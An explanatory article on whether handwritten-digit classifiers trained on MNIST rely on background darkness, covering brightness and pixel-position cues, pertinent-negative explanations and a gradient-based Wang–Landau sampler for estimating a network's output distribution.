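# Do digit classifiers rely on background darkness instead of digit shape?

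## What does it mean for a digit classifier to use the background?

A digit classifier is a program that labels images of handwritten digits, for example as "0" or "1". Most modern ones are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on thousands of labelled examples until the network labels most of them correctly. The best classifiers label more than 99 per cent of new images correctly, but that score doesn't show which property of the images they use.

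The shape of the pen stroke is the most obvious way to tell digits apart, but a classifier could also use the background. A written 1 usually takes less ink than a written 0, so a program could sort many examples of these two digits by the amount of dark space around the stroke. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, suggested that a network they had trained on zeros and ones relies heavily on the background. Testing this requires both experiments and a definition of "relies on the background", because a network can use a background in at least three ways.

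### The images

Researchers usually test digit classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, divides it into 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. US Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and no writer contributed to both parts. The original scans were black and white. The makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and the smoothing in this step produced the greys. They then placed the digit in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels, with its centre of mass at the middle.

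This preparation confines the stroke to a box of 400 pixels, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels in the frame are background, whatever the digit. It also centres the digit, so the middle of the frame usually falls on the stroke of a 1 and in the hole of a 0.

The network receives a list of 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one for each pixel, where 0 stands for background and 255 for full stroke. Papers differ on which of these values they call dark. LeCun and colleagues call 0 white and 255 black, as with ink on paper, whereas most later work displays 0 as black, with the digit as a light stroke on a dark ground. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) uses both conventions. Higher numbers mean darker pixels in its description of the data, but 0 means dark in its experiment. Under the common display convention, a "dark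 background" is a region of zeros.

Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, so a network for these images could receive 256⁷⁸⁴ different inputs, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸. The sampling research uses natural logarithms for its counts, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 4347. The set of all these images is the input space. MNIST makes up about one part in 10¹⁸⁸³ of it, and nearly all the rest looks like television static, with an average brightness about halfway between black and white.

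There are too many of these images to run a network on every one, so Zhang and Wiklicky divide the frame into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and make each block entirely dark or entirely bright. This leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, images, all too coarse to show a pen stroke.

### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same filters at every position of an image. Each filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds the products.

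Zhang and Wiklicky give the example of a two-by-two filter that detects borders, with two 1s in its left column and two −1s in its right column. Over the right-hand edge of a vertical stroke, where the two left pixels are 255 and the two right pixels are 0, the weighted sum is 510. Over a patch of even brightness, the sum is 0, whether the patch is black, grey or white. Over the left-hand edge of the stroke, the sum is −510, and many networks replace negative sums with 0.

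A filter with 1 in all four places instead measures brightness, since its sum is 0 over a black patch and 1020 over a white one. A convolutional network can learn both kinds of filter, and training determines the mixture.

One filter's responses across the whole image form a new grid called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps, so their responses can depend on larger patches of the image and more complicated arrangements of strokes. Designs such as LeNet and AlexNet then pass the final maps through fully connected layers, in which each number has its own weight (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

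A network can also end with average pooling, which replaces a filter's responses across the image with their mean and so discards where they occurred. Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed it as a substitute for the fully connected layers and observed that it "sums out the spatial information". The border filter has 27 × 27 = 729 positions on a 28-by-28 image, and a clean vertical stroke 20 pixels tall gives a mean response of about 14. If the stroke moves five pixels to the left, the mean stays the same, provided that the stroke remains clean and clear of the frame's edge.

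A two-class network that ends this way takes a weighted sum of the means, one for each filter in the last layer, and adds a constant to get a single number called the logit. In the network of Liu and colleagues, a positive logit means "1" and a negative logit means "0". The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a logit z into a probability that the image is a 1. A logit of 0 gives 50 per cent, 3 gives about 95 per cent, and −3 gives about 5 per cent. The classification is more confident when the logit is further from zero.

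### Test accuracy and shortcuts

Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for the training images and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Using any cue, meaning any property of an image that helps predict its label, can reduce the error. The procedure does not distinguish the cue that people have in mind from other cues.

A network with enough weights could memorise its training images, so researchers score it on a separate test set. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images drawn from the same source as the training images. It is very high on MNIST, where LeCun and colleagues list error rates from 12 per cent for a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, to 0.23 per cent for a committee of 35 convolutional networks.

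This kind of test detects memorisation, but it is much weaker at revealing which cue a network uses, because a cue that goes with the label in the training images will normally go with it in the test images too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the word "shortcut" for a rule that predicts the label on the training data but fails when the cue it uses is separated from the object. Its example is a network that recognises cows in pastures but misses them on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of "cow".

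They also trained a small fully connected network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer indicated the class.

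At least three rules fit the original images equally well: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test with the same layout and sizes cannot distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule. They add that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using the position shortcut. Such a network could still count bright pixels, because a brightness filter followed by average pooling does almost exactly that.

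Calling a cue a "shortcut" is partly a judgement about what people wanted the classifier to learn, because nothing in the training images marks shape as the right answer. Later work has kept the term. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, list background context, texture and colour among the cues that can be reliable in training and then fail.

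### Three ways to use a background

The background of a digit image is the set of pixels outside the pen stroke. A network can, for example, measure its total dark area. A rule based on this area might add up all 784 pixel values and answer "1" whenever the sum falls below some threshold. The rule ignores shape, since randomly shuffling an image's pixels doesn't change the answer. It works only to the extent that people use less ink for a 1 than for a 0, and it would fail on a small, thin 0 or a 1 written with a thick pen.

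Calling this a rule about the background in particular is a little misleading, though. When every pixel is either dark background or ink, more background means less ink, so a network that classifies by dark area could equally be described as classifying by the amount of ink.

A network can also use the positions of the dark pixels, which carry information about the digit's shape. The dark hole in the middle of a 0 is much of what makes it a 0. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) make the same point about the digit 1 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The evidence for a 1 is partly its vertical bar and partly the absence of the horizontal top bar that would make it a 7.

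*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method. Its algorithm searches for a small set of background pixels that would change the network's classification of an image if they were lit. For one image of a 3, it found a short horizontal line near the top that would change the classification to 5. The network therefore classified the image as a 3 partly because those pixels were dark.

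Knowing exactly which pixels are background also reveals which are stroke, so a classifier that uses the background can be reading the digit's shape, as its designers wanted. But it could also be using a much simpler rule. Because MNIST digits are centred in their frames, checking only whether the middle few pixels are dark would separate many zeros from many ones, though this rule would fail if someone moved the digits off centre. Evidence that a network is sensitive to which pixels are dark therefore does not show whether it uses a cue a few pixels across, something close to the full outline, or something in between.

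Finally, a network may use the brightness, colour or texture of the background itself. This is the familiar sense of using the background in photographs, where the look of grass or sky goes with certain objects. To study it with digits, researchers have to add the variation themselves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, describes replacing every pixel whose value is below 12 with a chosen colour and leaving the brighter pixels of the stroke unchanged. Such changes in background colour can lower the accuracy of trained classifiers.

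In ordinary MNIST, the background is almost always black, whatever the digit. Its color therefore doesn't help a network trained on these images learn to tell digits apart, though the amount and position of the dark area can. The network may still misclassify a digit on a red or grey background, because its filters will produce responses that never arose in training. Such errors would show that the network is sensitive to background changes, but not that it had been telling digits apart by their backgrounds.

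Liu and colleagues sampled images from the whole input space and saw that images with higher logits more often had a black background. They speculated that the network may rely heavily on the background to classify digits, and left more rigorous experiments to future work.

They did not say which sense of "background" they meant. One sense is the background's own appearance, which ranges from noisy grey to black in the sampled images and is what the word means in the research on photographs they cited. But a network trained on ordinary zeros and ones had no such variation to learn from, so if the suggestion is meant to explain how the network tells real digits apart, it has to be about either the amount of dark area or the positions of the dark pixels. A network that uses the amount of dark area has a shortcut and may barely respond to shape. If it uses the positions instead, it may be responding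 to the hole in the 0 and the empty space on either side of the 1, which would be odd to call a failure to recognise digits.

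## How much does background darkness reveal about the digit?

The mean of an image's 784 pixel values measures how much of the image is dark. A higher mean indicates more ink and a smaller dark background. In the MNIST training images, 1 is the dimmest digit by this measure and 0 is the brightest.

| Digit | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pixel value (0–255) | 19.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 44.2 |

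The ten values average 33.5, close to the mean of 33.6 in *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026), which sampled 500 images per digit.

Pixel counts show a similar pattern. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) classifies each pixel as either digit or background. On average, the background covers between 75.1 and 90 per cent of the image, depending on the digit, and it is largest for 1. An average 1 therefore has about 78 inked pixels, while the digit with the most ink averages about 195.

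A 1 is usually one short stroke and a 0 is a closed loop, so their background darkness should differ somewhat. Image preparation also contributes, because LeCun and colleagues kept each digit's proportions when they scaled it to fit the 20-by-20 box. A tall, narrow 1 therefore fills the height of the box but little of its width.

Other scripts have similar differences. In *BHDD* (2026), a dataset of handwritten Burmese digits in the same format as MNIST, the mean pixel value ranges from 12.5 for the 2, a thin hook, to 26.5 for the 0, a full circle.

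### Classifying by brightness alone

A simple program can guess the digit in an image from brightness alone. It computes the average brightness of each digit in the training images, then labels each new image with the digit whose average is closest. It gets 22.25 per cent of the 10,000 test images right, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing.

The score is low because eight of the ten averages lie between 29 and 39, and images of the same digit differ from each other by much more than the averages do. Part of this variation comes from stroke thickness. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) attributes the differences in thickness to the pen, how hard the writer pressed and the rescaling of the original scans by different factors.

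The task is much easier when the only digits are 0 and 1, whose averages are the furthest apart. To estimate how accurate a brightness rule would be for this pair, we need the spread within each digit as well as the two averages. We can estimate the spread by assuming that brightness follows a bell curve for each digit and that the standard deviation is the same fraction of the average for all ten. A fraction of 28 per cent would give the nearest-average program its actual score of about 22 per cent on the ten-digit task. The standard deviation would then be about 12 for 0s and 5 for 1s.

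A rule that labels every image below a threshold of 27 as "1" and every image above it as "0" would be right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. This is because the threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations from each mean, and on a bell curve that puts about 92 per cent of cases on the correct side.

This figure depends on the assumed spread. The accuracy would be about 97 per cent if the standard deviation were 20 per cent of the mean, and about 84 per cent if it were 40 per cent. Real brightness values may not follow a bell curve, and 0s and 1s may differ in their relative spread. Still, it's fairly safe to say that brightness is a strong cue for this pair of digits and a weak one for all ten. Liu and colleagues trained their network on this pair, for which the shortcut works best.

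The same estimate limits how much of a network's accuracy brightness could explain. The MNIST test set contains 2,115 images of 0s and 1s, and the threshold rule would get about 170 of them wrong. A network with at least 99 per cent accuracy would make at most 21 errors, so it would have to label most of those 170 images correctly. The paper's network scored near-perfectly, so it must have used something besides total brightness, at least for the images where brightness is misleading. It could still have relied on brightness for the rest.

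### Where the dark pixels are

The position of a dark pixel can reveal more than the total amount of darkness. For every pair of digits, *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) fits a formula to each pixel that converts the pixel's value into a probability for one of the two digits. It then selects the pixel that works best on the training images and tests it on new ones.

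A rule based on the best single pixel distinguished 0 from 1 correctly about 99 per cent of the time, well above the estimate for total brightness, even though it used only one of the 784 pixels. Using the best pixel for each pair of digits, only 15 of the 45 pairs reached 90 per cent accuracy, and the hardest pair, 3 and 5, reached 76 per cent.

Variance Explained's *Exploring handwritten digit classification* suggests why 0 and 1 are so easy to separate. It averages the images of each digit and notes that a few pixels at the centre usually have ink in a 1 but not in a 0, while the reverse is true of pixels at the digit's left and right edges. A rule that checks a central pixel uses shape very crudely, but it doesn't measure the darkness of the whole image.

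Some simple measurements combine the amount of ink with its position. *Machine learning with sub-diffraction resolution in the photon-counting regime* (2024), a study of classifying objects from very little light, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the square of its distance from a line through the centre and adds up the results. These sums separate 0s from 1s well in a sample of 300 images. A 0 has much of its ink far from the centre, which increases the sum, but a thicker stroke also increases it unless all the images have the same total brightness. The good separation therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the ink's position rather than its amount.

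When classifying all ten digits, the positions of bright and dark pixels matter far more than total brightness. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) trained a decision tree, which classifies an image by checking the values of individual pixels in sequence. It labelled 80 per cent of their test images correctly, while a convolutional network labelled 98 per cent correctly. They attribute the network's advantage to structures that span several pixels, such as curves and edges.

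Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, looked for the pixels that matter to a convolutional network that classifies all ten digits with 98.5 per cent accuracy. They changed one pixel at a time and measured how much the network's outputs changed. They created the starting images by drawing each pixel independently from the values it takes in real images.

When Hoyt and Owen drew the pixel values from images of 0s, a patch just left of the centre stood out because its effect on the network's probability for "0" depended heavily on the values of other pixels. They think the patch helps to distinguish 0s from 2s and 8s. This is some evidence that the network uses the position of the ink, since the patch lies roughly where a 0 has its hole. But the evidence is indirect, because drawing pixels independently produces speckled images that don't look like handwriting.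 Much of the effect also came from the last step of the network, which converts its scores into probabilities.

### When an absent stroke is evidence

Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for a finding whose absence supports a diagnosis. In an example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, a patient's cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. In a digit image, a pertinent negative is a set of background pixels that must stay dark for the network to keep its answer.

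The digits 4 and 9 are a good example. Many handwritten 4s are open at the top, and a horizontal line across the gap turns them into 9s. The algorithm of Dhurandhar and colleagues found such a line for a network with an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. Starting from an image x, it searches for an addition δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

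The algorithm can only brighten pixels. The first term, f, compares the network's score for its original answer with its highest score for any other digit. It reaches its minimum once another digit leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms penalise added ink, which keeps the change small and confined to a few pixels.

AE in the last term is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce images like those in its training set. It tends to reproduce unfamiliar images badly, so this term favours additions that leave the image looking like handwriting. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each term. The line that turns the 4 into a 9 was much clearer when the algorithm used the autoencoder.

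*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the input that would have led to a different output. A pertinent negative therefore shows which dark pixels a particular network is sensitive to, and these may not be the ones a person would pick.

Total brightness is nearly useless for telling a 4 from a 9. Their average pixel values differ by only 0.4, which adds up to little more than one fully lit pixel over the whole image. A network that separates these digits accurately has to use where the ink and gaps are, so its response to dark pixels is partly a response to shape.

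A network trained only on 0s and 1s may not have learned shape in this way. It never has to distinguish a 4 from a 9, and brightness alone would get it close to a good score. Dhurandhar and colleagues also expect pertinent negatives to be most useful for similar classes, and 0 and 1 are about as different as two digits can be.

### Separating ink from shape

Total brightness and shape usually indicate the same answer for a 0 or a 1, so a useful test needs images in which they don't. One option is to select 0s and 1s with the same total brightness. The existing test images include some, since a 1 written with a thick pen can be as bright as a 0 written with a thin one. On a set with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, matched for brightness, a network that used only total brightness would do no better than chance, while one that used shape could still tell the digits apart. However, such a set would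 be small and made up of unusual handwriting.

Another option is to redraw the same digit with thicker or thinner strokes, using a tool built by Castro and colleagues. The tool enlarges an image to four times its width and height, makes every pixel either black or white, and finds the line that runs along the middle of the stroke. The distance from this line to the edge of the stroke gives the thickness. The tool then thins or thickens the stroke by an amount proportional to its thickness and shrinks the image back to its original size. The thinned strokes are about 70 per cent thinner than the originals, and the thickened strokes are about twice as thick.

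If the amount of ink is roughly proportional to stroke thickness, thinning an average 0 lowers its mean pixel value from 44 to about 13, which is dimmer than an average 1. Thickening an average 1 raises its value from 19 to about 39, well above the threshold of 27. The brightness rule would misclassify both. It would still be right about most thickened 0s and thinned 1s, because these changes move the brightness further in the correct direction. A network that relies on brightness should therefore fail mainly on thinned 0s and thickened 1s. If it makes errors on all four kinds of image, the cause may instead be the unfamiliar strokes.

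Castro and colleagues found most of their altered digits very plausible, because stroke thickness already varies a lot in MNIST. Some changes could still damage a digit's shape, for example if a thickened stroke fills the hole in a small 0.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extended the tool so that researchers can set the stroke's thickness and brightness. Giving every digit the same thickness would not match the total ink, because the stroke of a 0 is longer than that of a 1. To match an average 0, an average 1 would need a stroke about 2.3 times as thick. Researchers could instead dim the 0 to about 44 per cent of its original brightness, leaving its outline unchanged. But Variance Explained found that relatively few MNIST pixels fall between blank and full ink. A network might therefore fail on the dimmed 0s because grey strokes are unfamiliar,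 so the thickened 1s would be a better first test.

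## How can one sample from all the images a network could receive?

Redrawing digits with thicker or thinner strokes tests a network on images close to its training data. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu and colleagues instead set out to survey the whole input space and estimate how many images receive each logit. They call these counts the output distribution. Their algorithm also saves example images for each range of logits, and these images suggested that the network might rely on dark backgrounds.

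### Why random images are not enough

The simplest approach would be to generate images at random. A program would pick each of the 784 pixel values independently, run the network on the resulting image and record the logit. After enough repetitions, a histogram of the logits would approach the output distribution.

Drawing images at random would take far too many tries to produce a digit. Almost every random image looks like static, whereas an image of a digit has hundreds of black pixels. The chance that 384 particular pixels all come out black is 1 in 256³⁸⁴, or about 1 in 10⁹²⁵. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10²⁶.

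Random images also tend to get similar logits, at least from a network that ends with average pooling. Such a network averages each filter's responses over hundreds of positions, so the random differences between two images mostly cancel out. The histogram would have one narrow peak and probably no samples at the logits that real digits get.

The usual way to reach rare cases is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random walk. The program starts with one image and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts or rejects according to a rule. The rule makes the walk visit images in proportions that the programmer chooses. If the programmer favours high logits, the walk tends to get stuck among the first high-logit images it reaches. Liu and colleagues wanted a walk that spends equal time at every logit, but the right proportions for such a walk depend on the output distribution, which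 they were trying to find.

### Logits as energies

Physicists had already worked on this problem. In the Ising model, for example, a magnet is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Each arrangement of the grid is called a configuration, and its energy is lower when more neighbours point the same way. The density of states is the number of configurations at each energy. Physicists can use it to calculate how the system behaves at any temperature, whereas an ordinary simulation covers one temperature at a time. In *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, Wang and Landau describe an algorithm they first published in 2001 for estimating the density of states.

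Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to networks by treating the image as the configuration and the logit as the energy. The output distribution is then the density of states. If y(x) is the logit of image x, the definition is

ρ(z) = Σₓ δ(z − y(x))

The sum runs over every image in the input space, counting each once, however unlikely anyone is to draw it. The Dirac delta function, δ, selects the images whose logit is z. In practice, a program groups logits into bins, so ρ(z) becomes the number of images whose logit falls in the bin around z. Liu and colleagues used 400 bins, each one unit wide, from −300 to 100.

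These counts are too large for a computer to store as ordinary numbers, so the program works with the natural logarithm:

S(z) = ln ρ(z)

Physicists call S the entropy. If S is 100 higher in one bin than in another, the first bin contains e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴³) times as many images.

The physics method is practical because there are few bins. Wang and Landau point out that the number of configurations grows exponentially with the size of a system, while the number of energy levels grows only linearly. Here, 256⁷⁸⁴ images fall into 400 bins, so the program estimates at most 400 numbers. But a walk may not move easily between the bins. Liu and colleagues note that energy functions in physics are relatively simple and symmetric, while modern networks are complex.

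### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, each black or white, and the network outputs the number of white pixels. There are 16 possible images.

| Lit pixels (output) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images, ρ | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| S = ln ρ | 0 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Share of random images | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Weight of each image, 1/ρ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |
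| Total weight of the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose a walk visits each image in proportion to 1/ρ, the inverse of the number of images that share its output. The six images with two lit pixels each have weight 1/6, so their total weight is 1. The single all-black image also has weight 1. The total is the same for every output, so each of the five outputs gets a fifth of the visits.

To produce these proportions, the program picks one pixel at random and proposes flipping it. It accepts the change with probability

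min(1, ρ(old)/ρ(new))

where "old" and "new" are the outputs before and after the flip. From an image with one lit pixel, a quarter of the proposals turn that pixel off, and the program always accepts these because 4/1 is more than 1. The other three quarters light a second pixel, and it accepts two thirds of these, since 4/6 is 2/3. From the all-black image, every proposal lights a pixel, and the program accepts a quarter of them.

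So if the walk spends equal time at 0 and 1 lit pixels, a quarter of its steps from each output lead to the other. It then moves equally often in both directions, which keeps the visits balanced. The same is true of all other pairs of neighbouring outputs.

The weighting makes little difference for images with four pixels but a huge difference for images with 784. A random black-and-white image with 784 pixels has about a 1 in 10²³⁶ chance of being completely black. A walk weighted by the inverse counts would land on that image in one step out of 785, on average.

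### Estimating the counts during the walk

For a real network, nobody knows ρ in advance. The Wang–Landau algorithm uses a running estimate instead and corrects it after every step. Let S̃ be the estimate of S.

S̃ starts at 0 in every bin, so the walk initially accepts every move. After each step, the program adds a small increment to S̃ in the walk's current bin, even if it rejected the move. The increment is the log of what Wang and Landau call the modification factor, and they start it at 1.

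The program accepts a proposed move with probability min(1, exp(S̃(old) − S̃(new))), where S̃ is the current estimate for each bin. A bin with many images gets many visits at first, so its S̃ rises and the program becomes less likely to return to it. If each visit adds 1 to S̃, and one bin has had three more visits than its neighbour, the program accepts only about 5 per cent of proposed moves from the neighbour into that bin.

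In the four-pixel example, S̃ rises fastest at first for the bin with two lit pixels, because that bin has the most images. Once its S̃ is about 1.79 higher than the all-black bin's, and the other differences are also right, all five bins get equal numbers of visits. Their S̃ values then rise at the same rate, so the differences between them stay roughly constant.

The method estimates only these differences, which give relative counts. To get absolute counts, the program shifts all the values of S̃ by the same constant so that the counts add up to the known size of the input space, which is 16 images in the example and 256⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST.

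An increment of 1 is too coarse for an accurate answer, since one visit multiplies the estimated count by e. Wang and Landau therefore keep a second histogram, H, which counts the visits to each bin. When H is roughly flat, they halve the increment, reset H to zero and continue with the same S̃. They consider H flat when every bin has at least a chosen percentage of the average number of visits, such as 95 per cent for a 32-by-32 Ising model. They stop when the increment falls below about 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 halvings from a starting value of 1.

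### Choosing which pixel to change

The original algorithm proposes changes at random, for example by picking one pixel and giving it a random new value. This works poorly for a network because, if the current image is static, nearly every change produces more static. The walk would need a long series of well-chosen changes to build a dark area or a stroke. S̃ makes the program more likely to accept those changes, but no more likely to propose them.

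Liu and colleagues took their proposals from Gibbs-with-Gradients, a method for sampling discrete data developed in *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021). It applies to any distribution whose log probability is a function f(x) plus a constant, and it favours changes that increase f. In black-and-white images of digits, for instance, flipping a pixel in the middle of the background or the stroke would usually make the image less probable, so the most promising pixels to flip are at the edge of the digit.

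Grathwohl and colleagues use the gradient of f to find promising changes. The gradient gives the rate at which f changes as each input changes, and a program can compute it for all the inputs at once by working backwards through the network. Computing f for every possible single-pixel change would require 199,920 runs of the network at each step, because a grey MNIST image has 784 pixels with 255 alternative values each.

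When each pixel xᵢ is 0 or 1, the estimated change in f from flipping pixel i is

dᵢ = −(2xᵢ − 1) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The factor in front is 1 for a black pixel, which can only become brighter, and −1 for a white pixel, which can only become darker. For a grey pixel, the program represents the value as a list of 256 entries, with a 1 at the current value and 0 everywhere else. It estimates the change from giving the pixel a new value by subtracting the gradient at the current value's entry from the gradient at the new value's entry.

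The program then picks one change at random, with probability proportional to exp(d/2). Dividing d by a smaller number would raise f faster, but it would often lead to images from which the reverse change is very unlikely, so the program would have to reject many moves. With a larger number, the program would waste more proposals on changes that lower f.

Favouring some changes over others would distort the results without a correction. The acceptance probability therefore includes a ratio of proposal probabilities:

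min(1, exp(f(x′) − f(x)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x))

Here x′ is the proposed image, q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and q(x|x′) is the probability of proposing x from x′. Calculating q(x|x′) requires another gradient, at x′.

The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, so it can be wrong about a pixel that jumps from black to white. These errors slow the walk down but don't bias it, because the acceptance rule uses the actual values of f. Grathwohl and colleagues proved that the loss of efficiency is limited when the gradient changes slowly, but this guarantee is weaker for a network whose gradient changes abruptly. For one Ising model, their method is at least 67 per cent as efficient per step as computing f for every change.

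### The combined algorithm

The gradient-based Wang–Landau sampler sets f(x) = −S̃(y(x)), so increasing f means moving to a bin with a lower estimated count. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂f/∂xᵢ = −S̃′(z) · ∂y/∂xᵢ

where S̃′(z) is the slope of S̃ at the current logit z. S̃ has a separate value for each bin and therefore no slope of its own, so the program first interpolates between the bins to get a continuous curve.

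The preprint's text defines f as S, but the algorithm in its appendix correctly uses −S. With S, the program would propose moves toward the most crowded bins and readily accept them, so the walk would stay among images of static. The acceptance rule in the text also fits −S.

The whole procedure is as follows.

1. Set S̃ and H to 0 in every bin. Choose a starting increment and a number of iterations.
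2. Start the iteration with an image from the test set.
3. Run the network on the current image x to get its logit z. Find the slope of the interpolated S̃ at z and the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels.
4. Use these to estimate how much each possible pixel change would lower S̃. Propose one change, with probability proportional to exp(d/2).
5. Run the network on the proposed image x′ and calculate the probability of proposing the reverse change. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(S̃(x) − S̃(x′)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)).
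6. Add the increment to S̃, and 1 to H, in the bin of the image that the walk is now on.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until H is flat. Liu and colleagues treat it as flat when the difference between the highest and lowest bins is smaller than the average bin.
8. Halve the increment, reset H to 0, keep S̃ and go back to step 2.

The four-pixel example shows what the proposal ratio does. Suppose the current image has two lit pixels, and S̃ rises by 1 for each additional lit pixel in this part of its range. Turning a pixel off would raise f by 1, and turning one on would lower it by 1. The program therefore gives each lit pixel a weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, and each dark pixel a weight of e^−0.5, or 0.61. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, it has a 0.37 probability of picking each lit pixel and a 0.13 probability of picking each dark one, so 73 per cent of proposals are for a darker image.

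Suppose the program proposes turning off one lit pixel. From the new image, which has one lit pixel, it would propose the reverse move with probability 0.17. The acceptance formula gives e¹ × 0.17/0.37, or about 1.3, so the program always accepts the move. For the reverse move, the formula gives about 0.77. Without the ratio of proposal probabilities, it would give e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the walk would visit darker images too often relative to their weights.

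The version of the algorithm in the appendix updates the bin the image was in before the move, while the version in the text updates the bin the image is in after the move, as in step 6. This makes little difference, because the appendix version counts the new image on the next pass.

The flatness check has to ignore bins that the walk has never reached, because otherwise the lowest bin would always be 0 and the histogram could never pass. Their rule is fairly loose, since a histogram could pass with bins ranging from 60 to 150 per cent of the average.

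The acceptance rule should use the interpolated S̃, as the algorithm in the appendix appears to do, rather than one fixed value per bin. For the MNIST network, the estimated S falls by more than 50 per unit of logit on average. With fixed values, nothing would push the walk across a bin towards the side with vastly fewer images.

To collect representative samples, the program saves images as it runs. Consecutive images differ by at most one pixel, so Liu and colleagues left 50,000 pixel changes between saved images. They collected 200 images for each five-logit range.

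### Checking the method on tiny images

The best way to test a counting method is to try it on a set of images small enough for a computer to count in full. Liu and colleagues cropped images of 0s and 1s from MNIST, shrank them to 5 by 5 pixels and made each pixel black or white depending on whether it was darker or brighter than the image's average. There are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, such images. They trained a small convolutional network that labelled 99.7 per cent of the test images correctly, then ran it on every possible image.

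Their sampler's output distribution matched the full count almost exactly after they scaled both to the same maximum. This is good evidence that the rules for proposing, accepting and counting work together as intended, but weaker evidence about the 28-by-28 case. The natural logarithm of the number of images is only about 17 for the small images, compared with 4347 for MNIST, so even the rarest logit value is not very rare. They also chose most of the sampler's settings on this small example.

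The MNIST results show that the counts cannot be exact at the larger size. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* reports that images with a logit of 18 are about e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than images with a logit around −55. The sampler found images at 18, so if the ratio were correct, there would be at least e⁵⁵⁰⁰ images around −55. But the whole input space contains only e⁴³⁴⁷ images, so the estimated ratio is too large by a factor of at least e¹¹⁵³.

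The run may have been too short. The reported distribution comes from the fifth iteration, when the program had halved the increment only a few times, whereas Wang and Landau halved it 27 times. Images could still become rarer as the logit rises, even if the decline is smaller than reported.

For the question about backgrounds, the sampled images matter more than the counts. An image is typical of its logit only if the walk has had time to move widely among the images that share that logit. Otherwise, the image may partly reflect the walk's route there. A flat histogram cannot rule this out, because it records how often the walk visited each bin, not how much of the bin the walk covered.

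### How much faster is it?

Liu and colleagues first checked their version of the original Wang–Landau algorithm on a 16-by-16 Ising model, then ran it on the MNIST network. After 60 million steps, which took about ten days, the algorithm had covered only logits from about −55 to −53. The gradient-based sampler reached positive logits in its first iteration and covered logits from −55 to 18 within two iterations.

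So the gradient greatly affects how far the walk gets, but the comparison doesn't give a speed ratio, because the preprint doesn't give the number of steps or the running time for the new sampler's two iterations. The new sampler may also have had a head start, because it begins each iteration with a real test image, and the test images have logits between −20 and 12. The preprint doesn't specify a starting image for the original algorithm.

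Running several walks in parallel is a common way to save time, but Liu and colleagues warn that letting them all write to the same bins gives incorrect counts. *Monte Carlo methods for massively parallel computers* (2017) describes a method that avoids this by dividing the energy range into overlapping windows, each with its own walks. Walks in neighbouring windows occasionally swap configurations. Within a window, the program checks each walk's histogram for flatness separately, then averages the walks' estimates before reducing the increment. It can then join the windows where they overlap.

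### Does the estimate converge?

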